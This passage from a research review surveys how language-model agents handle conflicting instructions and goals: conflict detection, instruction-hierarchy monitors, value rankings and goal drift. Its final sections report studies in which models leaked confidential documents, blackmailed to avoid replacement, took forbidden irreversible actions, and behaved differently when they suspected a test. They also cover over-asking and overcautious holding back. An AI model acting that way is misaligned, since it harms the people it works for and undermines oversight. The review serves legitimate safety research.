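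Zeng tried and failed to use these activations to restore obedience to the system prompt. Zeng took the average difference between activations on majority prompts and on system prompts, and added it to the activations on new system prompts. When asked for the capital of China, the model gave shorter answers whether the system prompt or the user had asked for brevity. Zeng interprets this as a general increase in instruction-following, but the test used only one question, so the model could equally have become more likely to write less. Adding a random vector also shortened some of the answers.

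### Stopping an agent when its instructions conflict

Huang, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?*, used activations to make agents stop. Their agents operate apps by looking at the screen and clicking, typing or scrolling. Some of the test instructions contradicted themselves, such as one to click "delete" to save a file. Others didn't fit the screen, such as one to click the red button when every button was blue. Only the first type is a conflict between goals in the usual sense, since the second is a single goal the agent can't achieve. In both cases, the correct response was to end the task and report failure.

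Five openly available models succeeded on 76% of feasible instructions but stopped on only 7% of conflicting ones. Sometimes an agent mentioned the conflict in its reasoning and clicked anyway, so detecting a conflict wasn't enough to make it stop.

The method Huang and colleagues developed has four steps:

1. For each type of conflict, take 300 pairs of instructions for the same screen, one feasible and one conflicting. Record the activations just before the agent chooses an action, and find the main direction in which the pairs differ.
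2. Find a second direction, which separates the activations for ending a task from those for carrying on.
3. When a new instruction arrives, measure the cosine between its activations and each conflict direction.
4. If either cosine exceeds its threshold, add the second direction to the activations, which makes the agent more likely to stop.

They also added a prompt that told the agent to check whether the instruction was feasible. With the prompt alone, the five models stopped on an average of 28% of conflicting instructions. With both the prompt and the activation method, they stopped on 59%, while success on feasible instructions fell from 76% to 73%.

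The conflict directions carry useful information. When the researchers removed the thresholds and pushed the agent towards stopping on every instruction, success on feasible tasks fell from 71% to 46% for one model and from 77% to 29% for another. Language models had written the conflicting instructions by altering feasible ones, so the directions might partly reflect signs of rewriting. But one agent improved from 19% to 73% on a separate set of impossible requests without readjustment, which suggests that the directions capture more than these signs.

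The method works less well when the conflict isn't visible at the start. In 50 longer tasks where the conflict emerged only after several steps, one agent stopped in 2% of cases by default, 12% with the prompt, and 36% with the full method. The measurement also identifies only the type of conflict, so the agent still has to work out what is wrong before it can tell the user.

### Whether goals can be read from a network at all

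In all these experiments, the researchers chose the objectives or instructions in advance. To find a conflict with a goal that nobody specified, they would first have to identify that goal. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that there is no objective way to measure whether a system is pursuing a goal.

Their argument begins with behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues define a system as directed towards a goal to the extent that one can predict its behaviour by assuming it is trying to achieve that goal. Suppose a mouse is in a maze that may contain cheese. If there is no cheese, every route is equally good, so a mouse looking for cheese can't be distinguished from one wandering at random. MacDermott's measure gives zero in that case, but Rajcic and Søgaard reply that it would give zero however the mouse behaved, even if it badly wanted cheese.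 Everitt and colleagues propose first measuring what an agent is able to do, then how much of that ability it uses for the task. This helps to separate inability from lack of interest.

An agent's behavior doesn't settle which goal it has. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. All three goals would produce the same run, and an observer could distinguish them only by replacing the cheese with something else. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside the network has the same problem. In one study they discuss, Xu and Rivera trained classifiers on the activations of networks trained with sparse and with dense feedback, and treated the sparse-feedback networks as goal-directed. Such a classifier can learn to tell the two groups apart, but whether the difference amounts to having a goal depends on the researchers' choice of examples.

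Arghal and colleagues provide evidence for the other side. They had GPT-OSS-20B navigate a grid to a goal square, and their probes could decode the goal's approximate location and the model's planned moves from its activations. This tests whether the network represents a goal that the researchers already know, whereas Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether there is a fact about which goal a system has, so they can both be right. Anyone can check the probe's answer against the square's actual location, but a network that was only describing the grid would also need to represent that location.

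Detecting a conflict here requires knowing whether collecting the key, which the model often did for no purpose, was a second goal or a distraction. Decoding the key's location wouldn't reveal this, because the model has to represent the key in either case. A stronger test would be to alter the represented location and see whether the model changes its route. A change would show that the representation guides the model's actions, but not whether the model is pursuing this key in particular or any key.

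## Whether language models notice and report conflicting instructions

An agent built on a language model receives goals as text, often from several sources at once, in addition to any goals the model may have picked up in training. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, list five sources: the operator's system prompt, a configuration file, the user, the output of a tool, and notes saved from an earlier session. In one of their tests, each source contained a different instruction for capitalising the field names in some data. The model, Qwen3-8B, followed the instruction in the tool output.

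An instruction hierarchy settles such conflicts by ranking the sources of the instructions. It usually puts the system prompt above the user and the user above tool outputs. OpenAI gives the example of a maths tutor whose developer has told it not to give away answers. If a student asks for just the solution to x² + 2x + 1 = 0, the tutor should help with the factoring instead.

A hierarchy can't settle a conflict between instructions of equal authority. *Are Dilemmas and Conflicts in LLM Alignment Solvable?* (2026) describes a user who asks for a summary of the morning's emails without sender names, then asks who the sender was. The user may have changed their mind or forgotten the earlier request. Telling the user that the instructions conflict matters most in cases like this because the agent has no rule for choosing between them.

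To disclose a conflict without a reminder, an agent has to notice it and then mention it. Recognising a conflict when asked is a separate and easier task. Researchers can test recognition with a yes-or-no question and disclosure by reading the reply, but a model that doesn't mention a conflict may have missed it, or noticed it and carried on. Activation probes don't fully distinguish these cases. The probes in *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), like Zeng's, predict which instruction the model will follow, and a model could encode that without registering a conflict.

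### Recognising a conflict and not mentioning it

In *ConInstruct*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used the same prompts to test whether models notice conflicting instructions and whether they report them. They wrote 100 basic requests, such as drafting an email, and had GPT-4o add requirements about content, keywords, phrases, length, format and style. GPT-4o then wrote further requirements that contradicted these. Six of the nine conflict types involve two requirements of the same kind, such as "exactly five sentences" and "at least ten sentences". The other three involve requirements of different kinds, such as a required phrase that clashes with the required style. Annotators corrected the results. The researchers added one contradiction at a time to produce 864 prompts, and used the 100 requests without contradictions as a control.

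The researchers asked each model whether an instruction contained a conflict, and scored the answers with F1. This measure combines precision (the share of reported conflicts that are real) with recall (the share of real conflicts that the model reports):

> F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

DeepSeek-R1 had the highest average F1, 91.5%, followed by Claude 4.5 Sonnet with 87.3%. A model that answered "yes" every time would score about 66% on this test, so Gemini 1.5 Flash's 67.1% is no evidence that it can recognise conflicts. F1 also doesn't show whether a model's mistakes are missed conflicts or false reports. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's scores on the nine conflict types imply that it missed about 12 of the 864 real conflicts and reported a conflict in 26 of the 100 instructions that had none.

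He and colleagues then had six models carry out conflicting instructions, without asking the models about the conflicts. With one or two conflicts in the instruction, GPT-4o answered without mentioning them 97.5% of the time. Claude 4.5 Sonnet alerted the user most often, but in only 45% of cases. It asked for clarification in 36%, and in 9% it chose a resolution itself and told the user. DeepSeek-R1 was the best at recognising conflicts but usually didn't mention them. The Claude models acknowledged conflicts more often when the instruction contained more of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, did so in 32% of responses when there were one or two conflicts and in 64% when there were five or six.

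A prompt that told models to check for conflicts and ask about them changed their behaviour dramatically. He and colleagues tried it on four older models, using instructions with one conflict and instructions with none:

| Model | Asked about a real conflict, without the prompt | Asked about a real conflict, with the prompt | Asked although there was no conflict, with the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
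| GPT-4o | 1% | 96% | 40% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 96% | 53% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 82% | 28% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 2% | 84% | 22% |

Without the prompt, none of the models asked about non-existent conflicts, but with it GPT-4o mini interrupted more than half of the users who had given it consistent instructions. Part of the improvement therefore came from the models asking more often, whether or not there was a conflict.

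### Two personas with equal authority

In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap when the conflict was between roles. They tested GPT-4o mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and the open-weight models Qwen3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Each system prompt assigned two opposing personas and gave neither priority. The eight pairs included a buyer who wants the lowest price with a seller who wants the highest, and a risk-taker with a risk-avoider.

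The models then either answered a question about whether the two personas were compatible or did an ordinary task, such as advising on whether to bet a day's income at the horse races.

| What the response said about the conflict | Asked about compatibility | Doing a task |
|---|---|---|
| The personas are incompatible | 33% | 7% |
| There is a tension between them | 63% | 43% |
| Nothing | 4% | 50% |

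Models therefore raised the conflict in 96% of answers to the direct question and in half of their task responses. The gap probably overstates how much the models were holding back. All the pairs were opposing, so there is no false-alarm rate to compare with the 96%, and the question itself suggests that something may be wrong. In some tasks, the model may also have had no conflict to report, since a very helpful assistant and a very cautious one can give the same answer to a harmless question. Under most prompts, the model also had to reply in the first person as a single character, which discourages comments on the set-up.

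In 45% of task responses, the model took one persona's side. It blended the two in 30%, presented them as separate viewpoints in 23%, and declined or asked which to follow in 2%.

Even the blended answers often favoured one persona. A judge model, DeepSeek-V3.2, scored each response from −2 (fully one persona) to +2 (fully the other), and 35% of the apparent compromises were off the midpoint. When the personas were a buyer and a seller, 62% of compromises leaned towards the buyer and 7% towards the seller. When they were a quantitative analyst and a plain-speaking explainer, 45% leaned towards the explainer and 2% towards the analyst. With GLM-5.2 as the judge, the overall share off the midpoint was 54%, so the measured frequency depends on the judge. For the analyst and the explainer, Lee and colleagues also counted digits, which does not require a judge model. Many answers contained far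 fewer digits than those of a model given only the analyst persona.

Models more often kept the viewpoints separate when the prompt described two simultaneous personas, and more often took a side when it merged the personas' traits into one description without naming them. A developer who combines two roles into one paragraph may therefore make the conflict between them harder for users to see.

### Where the instruction hierarchy fails

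If one instruction outranks another, researchers can check whether the model obeyed the right one. Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, looked for the point at which reasoning models go wrong. They divide the task into three stages:

1. **Identification:** find the relevant instructions.
2. **Resolution:** work out which of them apply, given the ranking.
3. **Realisation:** write a response that follows those instructions.

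Researchers gave models a system instruction and a conflicting user request, separated by zero, four or eight unrelated exchanges. When a response broke the system instruction, a judge model read the written reasoning and picked the earliest stage that had failed. Written reasoning is an imperfect record of what a model computes, so the stage the judge picked may not be where the computation failed.

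Models generally disobeyed more often as the distance between the instructions grew, but for different reasons. On formatting rules, Qwen3.6-35B mostly failed at resolution when the instructions were adjacent, and increasingly failed to identify the system instruction when more text separated them. Gemma-4-31B showed the same shift towards identification failures, though it disobeyed less often. Claude Sonnet 4.6's failures on safety rules were mostly at realisation. In one safety test, the system prompt contained a secret code and an instruction not to reveal it, and the user asked for pseudocode describing the system's instructions. The model's reasoning included the requirement to keep the code out of the response, but the response contained it.

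In a separate test, Gemma-4-31B could identify a conflict between instructions even when it failed to follow the higher-priority one. The system prompt told the model to respond only in English, and the user later asked it to rewrite an answer in French. The model kept to English 61.7% of the time after one unrelated exchange and never after eight. When Kariyappa and Suh asked it whether the request conflicted with a higher-priority instruction, its accuracy was close to perfect at every number of exchanges tested.

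They used this ability to build two monitors that need no extra training. While the main copy of the model writes, the input monitor runs a second copy that looks only for conflicts in the conversation. If it finds one, the program discards the draft, adds a warning to the conversation and starts again. The output monitor checks the finished draft and has the model revise it if it breaks a higher-priority instruction.

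The output monitor reduced violations of formatting rules by 81–99% in Gemma-4-31B, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3. In a test with Gemma, it increased the median response time by 48%, compared with 17% for the input monitor. When formatting instructions were compatible, the input monitor gave an unnecessary warning in 0.2% of cases with Gemma, 2.4% with GPT-5.3 and 12.2% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Those rates exclude warnings that a judge considered defensible, so users might see more warnings. The monitors helped less against an attacker who kept adapting. For GPT-5.3, the input monitor was the better of the two and reduced successful attacks by 45%.

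These monitors make models more obedient, but they don't disclose the conflict to the user, because their warnings go only to the model. Adding disclosure would be a small change, since the input monitor already records both instructions and explains why they conflict. But a developer may have good reasons to withhold part of that record. The monitor's prompt forbids it to repeat secrets in its warnings, and a full explanation of why the model won't reveal a code could give the code away.

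Models also do much better with two levels of authority than with many. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) presents a test with up to 12 levels. Pandey (2026), in *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents*, reports that the best of ten models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got only 42.7% of this test right. GPT-5.4 got 39.5%, despite scoring over 99% on ordinary two-level tests.

### Agents that act first

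Failing to report a conflict is riskier when the model can act as well as write. Pandey tested Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-OSS-20B on conflicts between a user's saved preferences and a skill file, which contains a developer's standard procedure for a task. In one scenario, the saved preferences and the skill file named different servers for deploying software.

In 89% of 1,383 runs, the agent disclosed nothing. When it acted by calling a tool, it sent no text with 98.8% of the calls. A count of text sent with the call would miss any explanation the model gives after the tool returns a result, but by then the model has already deployed the software. The silence figures are more likely to be upper bounds than the lower bounds Pandey describes, because a program searched the replies for set phrases, and any disclosure it missed counted as silence.

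Pandey also tried adding a rule that the skill file takes precedence. GPT-OSS-20B then stopped to ask in 7% of runs instead of 20%. Asking less often is reasonable if the conflict is about which server to use, because the rule settles it. But in some scenarios, the user's saved memory forbade an irreversible action, such as deleting accounts, that the skill file required. GPT-OSS-20B went ahead in 28% of these cases without the rule and 90% with it, although the rule didn't mention permissions. A developer who adds such a rule to stop needless questions could therefore also make the model more likely to take actions the user has forbidden.

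In Laddha's much larger test of 14 open-weight models, at most 2.92% of the replies to two-way conflicts flagged the conflict or hedged. That figure covers only replies that followed one of the instructions, so it excludes cases where a model stopped and asked instead.

When a model doesn't report a conflict, users can't easily guess which instruction it followed. Laddha et al. found that when two conflicting instructions were in the same message, models followed the earlier one 72–95% of the time. He et al. found that models were more likely to follow the later one. The two groups used different models and tasks, and users can't safely treat either result as a rule.

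*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that newer models still had trouble with conflicting constraints. The test pairs an ordinary task with a version that has one change, which makes refusing or asking the correct response. Stopping without an explanation doesn't count as a success. In the conflicting-constraints category, agents completed an average of 90% of the ordinary tasks across 17 models but correctly held back on only 41% of the conflicting ones. When only pairs whose ordinary version the model could do are counted, Claude Opus 4.7 held back correctly on 76%, Gemini 3.1 Pro on 65%, GPT-5.5 on 43% and GPT-5.4 on 24%. Each category had only 30–39 pairs, so small differences between models mean little.

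Some disclosures came too late to be useful. In one task, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other.

GPT-6 Astra seems to behave differently. *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI's guide for developers, says the model is more likely than earlier ones to ask for clarification instead of making assumptions. Conflicting guidance in a skill file may make it pause and block work early. OpenAI suggests prompting the model to name the file responsible and quote the relevant instruction, which would give the user a usable description of the conflict. The guide gives no figures for how often the model notices conflicts or asks unnecessary questions, so its behaviour can't be compared directly with the results above.

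### Why models stay silent

Models, especially small ones, sometimes fail to report conflicting instructions because they can't recognise the conflict. This can't explain most of GPT-4o's failures, since a single prompt raised the share of conflicts it asked about from 1% to 96%. Limited attention is a more plausible explanation. A model does well when its only task is to find conflicts, but during a long task it may never refer back to an instruction from eight exchanges ago.

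Training to complete tasks is another likely cause. Liu and colleagues cite Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian's argument that scoring agents only on completed tasks biases them towards compliance. Liu and colleagues' own results fit this argument. A model that completed the ordinary version of a task was, if anything, slightly less likely to hold back on the other version. Newer models in the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families became better at completing tasks and worse at holding back, while the Claude and Gemini families became better at holding back. This suggests that developers' choices matter, but none of these studies tested this by training the same model in two ways.

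Grading can unintentionally penalise models for asking questions. Suppose a grader awards one point for each requirement that a response meets, and two of an email's eight requirements contradict each other. A model that ignores the conflict can score seven out of eight. A model that asks which requirement to drop scores zero because it has written no email, unless the grader can reply and wait for the finished version. Training on such scores would teach a model not to ask. This is a good reason to suspect that grading discourages questions, but direct evidence would require changing the grader and training again.

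### The cost of asking too often

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) cites earlier work in which asking for clarification before writing code reduced bugs, and recommends asking questions whose answers could change a decision. Such questions are hard to find. *CONTRA* (2026) describes an earlier system, ClarifyGPT, that writes several programs for the same request and asks about the points where they behave differently. ClarifyGPT asks many unnecessary questions, because the programs can also differ when one of them has a bug.

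Unnecessary questions add up quickly at the false-alarm rates He reported. If 100 out of every 1,000 instructions contained a conflict, GPT-4o with the checking prompt would ask about 96 of those and about 360 of the 900 consistent ones, so almost four in five of its questions would be unnecessary. If it would otherwise have resolved half of the conflicts wrongly, its 456 questions would prevent 48 mistakes. Asking would be worthwhile only if a mistake were worse for the user than about ten interruptions. Deleting the wrong customer's account is easily that bad, but writing an email with five sentences instead of ten probably isn't.

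For minor, reversible choices, an agent can pick an option and mention the conflict in its reply, as Claude 4.5 Sonnet did in 9% of cases. The user doesn't have to wait and can correct the choice afterward. In a suggested prompt for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI similarly instructs the model to do all the work it already has permission for and ask only before a final step such as publishing a site. The prompt also prohibits unsolicited warnings about hypothetical risks, so developers who use it should check that the model still reports real conflicts.

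The models that Liu and colleagues tested didn't adjust their caution to the stakes. Across all types of problem, they correctly held back on 58.5% of tasks that would change something, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and on 61.8% of tasks that only asked for information. By contrast, OpenAI says that when a user doesn't answer a question, GPT-6 Astra continues with reasonable assumptions where appropriate but waits for a reply on important decisions.

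## Inferring an agent's priorities from what it does under conflict

A language model that resolves a conflict without mentioning it often favours one side, and its choices over many conflicts may follow a pattern. Researchers use such patterns to infer unwritten priorities among values such as privacy and honesty, which are broader than goals and bear on many decisions. They put the model in situations where it can't fully serve two values at once, record which one it serves, and look for a ranking that accounts for its choices.

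### Turning choices into a ranking

Suppose a model faces 30 dilemmas for each pair of three values. It chooses privacy over care in 20 of them, care over creativity in 20, and privacy over creativity in 24. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to rank things from pairwise comparisons, gives each value a strength w and assumes that:

> probability of choosing i over j = wᵢ ÷ (wᵢ + wⱼ)

Strengths of 4 for privacy, 2 for care and 1 for creativity reproduce the choices exactly. For example, the formula predicts that privacy beats creativity in 4/(4+1) of the 30 dilemmas, or 24. Elo ratings, which come from chess, put the strengths on a logarithmic scale, where doubling a strength adds about 120 points.

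Suppose instead that the model chooses creativity over privacy in 20 of the 30 dilemmas, and the other results stay the same. Privacy beats care, care beats creativity and creativity beats privacy, so the choices form a cycle and no ranking fits them all. A program can still fit strengths to these choices, but because each value wins 30 of its 60 comparisons, the best fit gives all three the same strength and predicts an even split for every pair. Anyone who saw only the strengths would conclude that the model was indifferent, although it has a two-to-one preference within every pair.

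A cycle may be due to chance or to the wording of the questions. It can also come from a mixture of consistent rankings. If the model follows one of these three at random each time, it will on average make the choices above:

- privacy, care, creativity
- care, creativity, privacy
- creativity, privacy, care

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested seven open-weight models for such mixtures. In one task, the models chose which of two people a self-driving car should sacrifice. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. A single score for each item, plus random noise, could almost never produce the models' choices, even when the wording and the order of the options were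 kept fixed.

A model can fail this test without having cyclic preferences. If it chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% and A over C only 80%, it fails, but the ranking A, B, C still fits its choices. A mixture of rankings often predicted new choices better than a single ranking, but the method also produced mixtures where competing values can't be the cause. When OLMo 3 7B compared the populations of US cities, which have one correct order, the effective number of rankings was 4.9. Some of the extra rankings may therefore reflect gaps in the model's knowledge.

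Cycles become rarer as models become more capable, according to Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, who tested 20 models.

### Dilemmas between values

Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, drew 16 values from the principles that Anthropic and OpenAI publish for their models. They had a language model write dilemmas with two possible actions and identify the values behind each action. In one dilemma, an AI system discovers that another AI has been faking some of its medical results, but reporting this would stop trials that are helping dying patients. If the model being tested chooses to report it, that counts as a win for truthfulness over protection. The researchers ran more than 20 models through 3,000 dilemmas and calculated an Elo rating for each value.

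The leading models all ranked privacy first or second and creativity, adaptability and learning near the bottom. They differed on care, which was in the top three for Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3 but tenth for GPT-4.1 and eleventh for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In one dilemma, an AI writing teacher has instructions to grade only technique, but a student's essay contains a hidden plea for help with trouble at home. Gemini and DeepSeek reported the plea to a human, while GPT-4.1 and Claude didn't.

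An action often reflects several values, and choosing it counts as a win for all of them. A value that usually appears alongside privacy could therefore rank high without influencing the model. The ratings also ignore how much is at stake. A minor breach of privacy that saves a life counts the same as a major one that saves a few minutes.

The dilemmas are also hypothetical. Wang and colleagues object to treating hypothetical choices as revealed preferences, and in their own experiments the model had to start work on whichever task it chose. All 20 models tended to avoid questions whose honest answer the user wouldn't welcome. Such questions rated 310 Elo points lower, so a model would choose an otherwise similar question over one of them about six times out of seven. A model that can choose its tasks can thus avoid a conflict between honesty and pleasing the user, and a test that forces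 it to answer wouldn't reveal this avoidance.

### Stress tests of written specifications

Developers do write some priorities down. OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, is a long document that describes how its models should behave. Its principles can conflict in situations that its writers didn't foresee, and Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, searched for such situations on a large scale:

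1. They started from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations and sampled 150,000 pairs.
2. Language models wrote a user request that set the two values in each pair against each other, along with versions in which the user clearly leaned towards one of them.
3. Twelve models answered the requests. Another model scored each answer from 0 (strongly against a value) to 6 (strongly for it).
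4. The researchers measured disagreement as the standard deviation of the twelve scores, using whichever of the two values gave the larger figure.

Over 70,000 of the more than 300,000 scenarios produced substantial disagreement. The researchers checked the answers of five OpenAI models against the Model Spec, using the majority vote of three language models as judges. All five answers were judged doubtful or in breach in 1.1% of randomly picked scenarios, 5.1% of scenarios where the OpenAI models disagreed strongly with each other, and 9.7% of scenarios in the band with the most disagreement.

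Some of these failures come from contradictions in the document. If a user asks for information that could be dangerous but also has legitimate research uses, answering may break a safety principle, while refusing breaks the principle of assuming good intentions. Each such scenario describes circumstances in which two principles conflict, as a boundary condition does for the mine pump. But each scenario is a single example rather than a general formula, so engineers still have to work out what the examples have in common.

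Disagreement between models is only a rough guide to where these conflicts are. All the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, but Zhang, Sleight and colleagues see a conflict there between factual accuracy and a principle of presenting any point of view. The judges also disagreed with each other in about 30% of cases, often because they read the same principle differently. Counting every case where at least one judge objected raises the 9.7% to 49.4%.

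### Questionnaires and concrete conflicts

Asking a model about its priorities takes much less computation than running it through thousands of dilemmas, but its answers can differ greatly from its choices. Chiu and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 1,200 questions, such as which of two values was more important. Both models ranked privacy 14th of 16 values in their answers, although it ranked first in their dilemma choices. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.12 for GPT-4o and −0.32 for Claude. With only 16 values, neither figure is clearly different from zero, so the rankings appear to be unrelated rather than reversed.

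Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, found that newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, expressed values differently in a questionnaire than under conflict. They gave ten models a standard psychological questionnaire about ten basic human values, then 1,440 questions that set opposing values against each other. One question is about a country that wants to build a dam to dominate its region, which would harm ecosystems downstream. GPT-4o scored how strongly each answer expressed a value, from 1 to 6. The table shows how far some values rose or fell relative to the others between the questionnaire and the conflict questions.

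| Value | Average change | Models that changed in this direction |
|---|---|---|
| Tradition | +0.78 | 10 of 10 |
| Self-direction | +0.65 | 8 of 10 |
| Benevolence (the welfare of people close to you) | +0.64 | 10 of 10 |
| Power | −0.38 | 9 of 10 |
| Universalism (the welfare of all people and nature) | −0.53 | 8 of 10 |
| Conformity | −0.99 | 9 of 10 |

A model can agree with every statement in a questionnaire, but in a conflict it has to choose between values. A value's score in the conflicts also depends on which values it is paired against, so some of the changes may be due to the pairings. The pairings can't explain all of the changes, because benevolence and universalism were paired against the same two values, power and achievement, and one rose while the other fell.

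The priorities were also easy to change. When the researchers asked the models to argue for one side or the other, the scores moved in the expected direction for 93 of the 100 combinations of model and value. An instruction to treat one value as supreme put that value first in all 20 tests. This shows that the models can play a role, but they may still have stable priorities when nobody assigns them a role.

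Part of the gap between stated and shown priorities comes from forcing models to choose. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) repeated Chiu's comparison with 24 models and let them answer that two values were equal or that it depended. On the abstract questions, every model gave such answers at least 48% of the time. When they left these answers out of the stated rankings, the rankings matched those from the dilemmas much better, and the correlation for Llama 3.1 405B rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. But when they allowed the same answers in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, because few definite choices were left to rank.

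The format can also affect which values a model favours. In *Generative Value Conflicts Reveal LLM Priorities*, Andy Liu and others found that models shifted from protective values, such as harmlessness, towards personal ones, such as the user's autonomy, when they no longer had to pick one of two options. Putting a desired ranking in the system prompt brought the models' choices about 23% closer to that ranking when it contained three values, but only 4% closer when it contained six. When Mahajan's group prompted each model with its own stated ranking of 16 values, the model's choices often matched the ranking less well than before. Models can apparently follow an instruction to put one value first much more easily than a long ranking.

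Similar gaps appear in practical work. In *Are We Aligned?*, Yamani, Baslyman and Ahmed (2025) asked models to rate values such as fairness and privacy, settle trade-offs between them, and then prioritise software requirements. To limit the effect of wording, they put each trade-off both ways, for example "ensuring privacy while reducing fairness" and the reverse. The models' stated values often didn't match the requirements they put first.

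### Goal drift

These tests all use separate questions, but an agent may work on one task for hours and can gradually depart from its instructed goal, which researchers call goal drift. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, studied this in coding agents running on GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1. Each agent had a standing instruction that put one value above another. For example, the instruction might require it to export user records in full, for data quality, or to anonymise them, for privacy. The agent carried out 12 programming tasks in a row. In half the set-ups, comments in the code favoured the opposite value.

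Each set-up was run ten times. The effect of the pressure is the difference between runs with and without the comments. If pressure works better in one direction than the other, the model probably holds one of the values more strongly.

GPT-5 mini always followed an instruction to export full records when it was under no pressure, but broke it almost every time when comments pressured it to do so. Similar comments had almost no effect when the instruction was to anonymise the records. It also broke an instruction that put efficiency above security more often as it worked, and its violation rate reached 100% by the ninth task. Haiku showed a similar preference for privacy, but Grok was more likely to give up privacy for data quality.

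This asymmetry is good evidence of a preference only if the arguments were equally persuasive in both directions, and it is easier to write a strong argument for protecting personal data than for exposing it. Drift may also sometimes be reasonable. An agent told to put passwords in the code might read a security warning and conclude that the instruction is out of date. Asking would be better, but breaking the instruction doesn't prove that the agent always ranks security first.

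An agent can also pick up drift from another agent's work. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, used a simulated investment fund in which the agent's goal was to maximise profit, while messages pressed it to reduce emissions. They measured drift as:

> 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in stocks that serve the goal − money in stocks that don't) ÷ total budget

For an agent that has invested its whole budget, this measure is the share of its money in the wrong stocks. Over 30 steps, every model except the older GPT-4o mini stayed close to zero. The researchers then gave the other models the decision record of a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted and had them take over from it. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued the drift, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini returned to the goal. In a harder test, where the agent had to pursue low emissions for 32 steps and then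 switch to profit, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered from the earlier agent's mistakes within ten steps.

Inherited drift makes an agent's priorities hard to infer, because its choices may reflect its context more than any ranking of its own. Some of the drift may also be inertia. In the harder test, many models put new money into the right stocks but didn't sell the wrong ones they already held. GPT-5 mini had trouble sticking to the goal when the prompt didn't make clear that existing holdings counted as part of the budget, but had no trouble once it did. How well a model obeyed the system prompt in a direct conflict with the user was a poor predictor of how well it resisted drift.

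### When an employer changes direction

In 2025, Anthropic tested 16 models as email assistants at fictional companies. The system prompt gave the model a goal, such as serving American interests. In some versions the company adopted a strategy that conflicted with this goal, in others it planned to replace the model, and in others it did both. Researchers could then compare the versions to tell which factor affected the model's behavior.

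A conflict between goals was enough to make every model leak confidential documents in some runs, at rates from 4% to 100%, even when the model was assured that the company wouldn't replace it. When there was neither a goal conflict nor a threat, only one model leaked anything, in one run out of a hundred.

A 2026 test ran Anthropic's blackmail scenario on three smaller open-weight models (8 to 70 billion parameters). Goal conflict alone never led to blackmail, and the threat of replacement alone led to it in at most 1% of runs, but both together led to it in 3–28%. This is consistent with the earlier result because the two scenarios offer different harmful actions. Leaking documents to a company that shares the model's goal directly serves that goal, while blackmail is mainly useful for stopping the replacement.

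In later tests of the same scenario, five newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, blackmailed in 0–1% of runs, while DeepSeek V3.2 did so in 94%. The low rates may reflect better training. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic has reported substantial progress on its original blackmail tests. But the scenario was public by then, and one of the five, Claude Sonnet 4.6, explicitly identified it as a test.

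A model's behaviour can change greatly when it suspects it is being tested. When Anthropic told Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether it was in a test, the model concluded that the situation was real in 21% of 500 runs, and blackmailed in 55.1% of those. It concluded that it was in a test in 65% of runs, and blackmailed in 6.5% of those. A low blackmail rate in a test may therefore understate how often a model would blackmail in real use. However, the two groups of runs may have differed in other ways, because the model reached each conclusion by itself. Anthropic also cautions that the model's written reasoning may not reflect what drove its behaviour.

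The scenarios are also contrived. Anthropic wrote the emails to suggest that the harmful action was the only way to protect the goal, and it reports that models preferred ethical ways of achieving their goals when these were available. Such a test shows which priority prevails when there is no alternative, whereas an agent in a real company could usually wait, compromise or ask someone. In their 2026 tests, Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios in which models fail and tailored some to particular models. They warn that 20 runs per model are enough to show that a behaviour recurs but not to rank the models.

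### Is a ranking a goal?

A ranking predicts which value a model will favor in a conflict, but it doesn't show that the model is trying to bring anything about. A model might choose privacy in every dilemma it is given and otherwise do nothing to protect privacy. Chawla and colleagues claim only that models behave as if they had preference orderings, and Wang and colleagues define preferences as dispositions to choose one thing over another.

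A ranking is more than a summary of past choices if it predicts new ones. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had models choose between pairs of options, such as two drugs that scored low, medium or high on efficacy, safety, durability and how reliably patients would take them. They fitted a weight β to each attribute:

> log-odds of choosing A = constant + β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + β₃d₃ + β₄d₄

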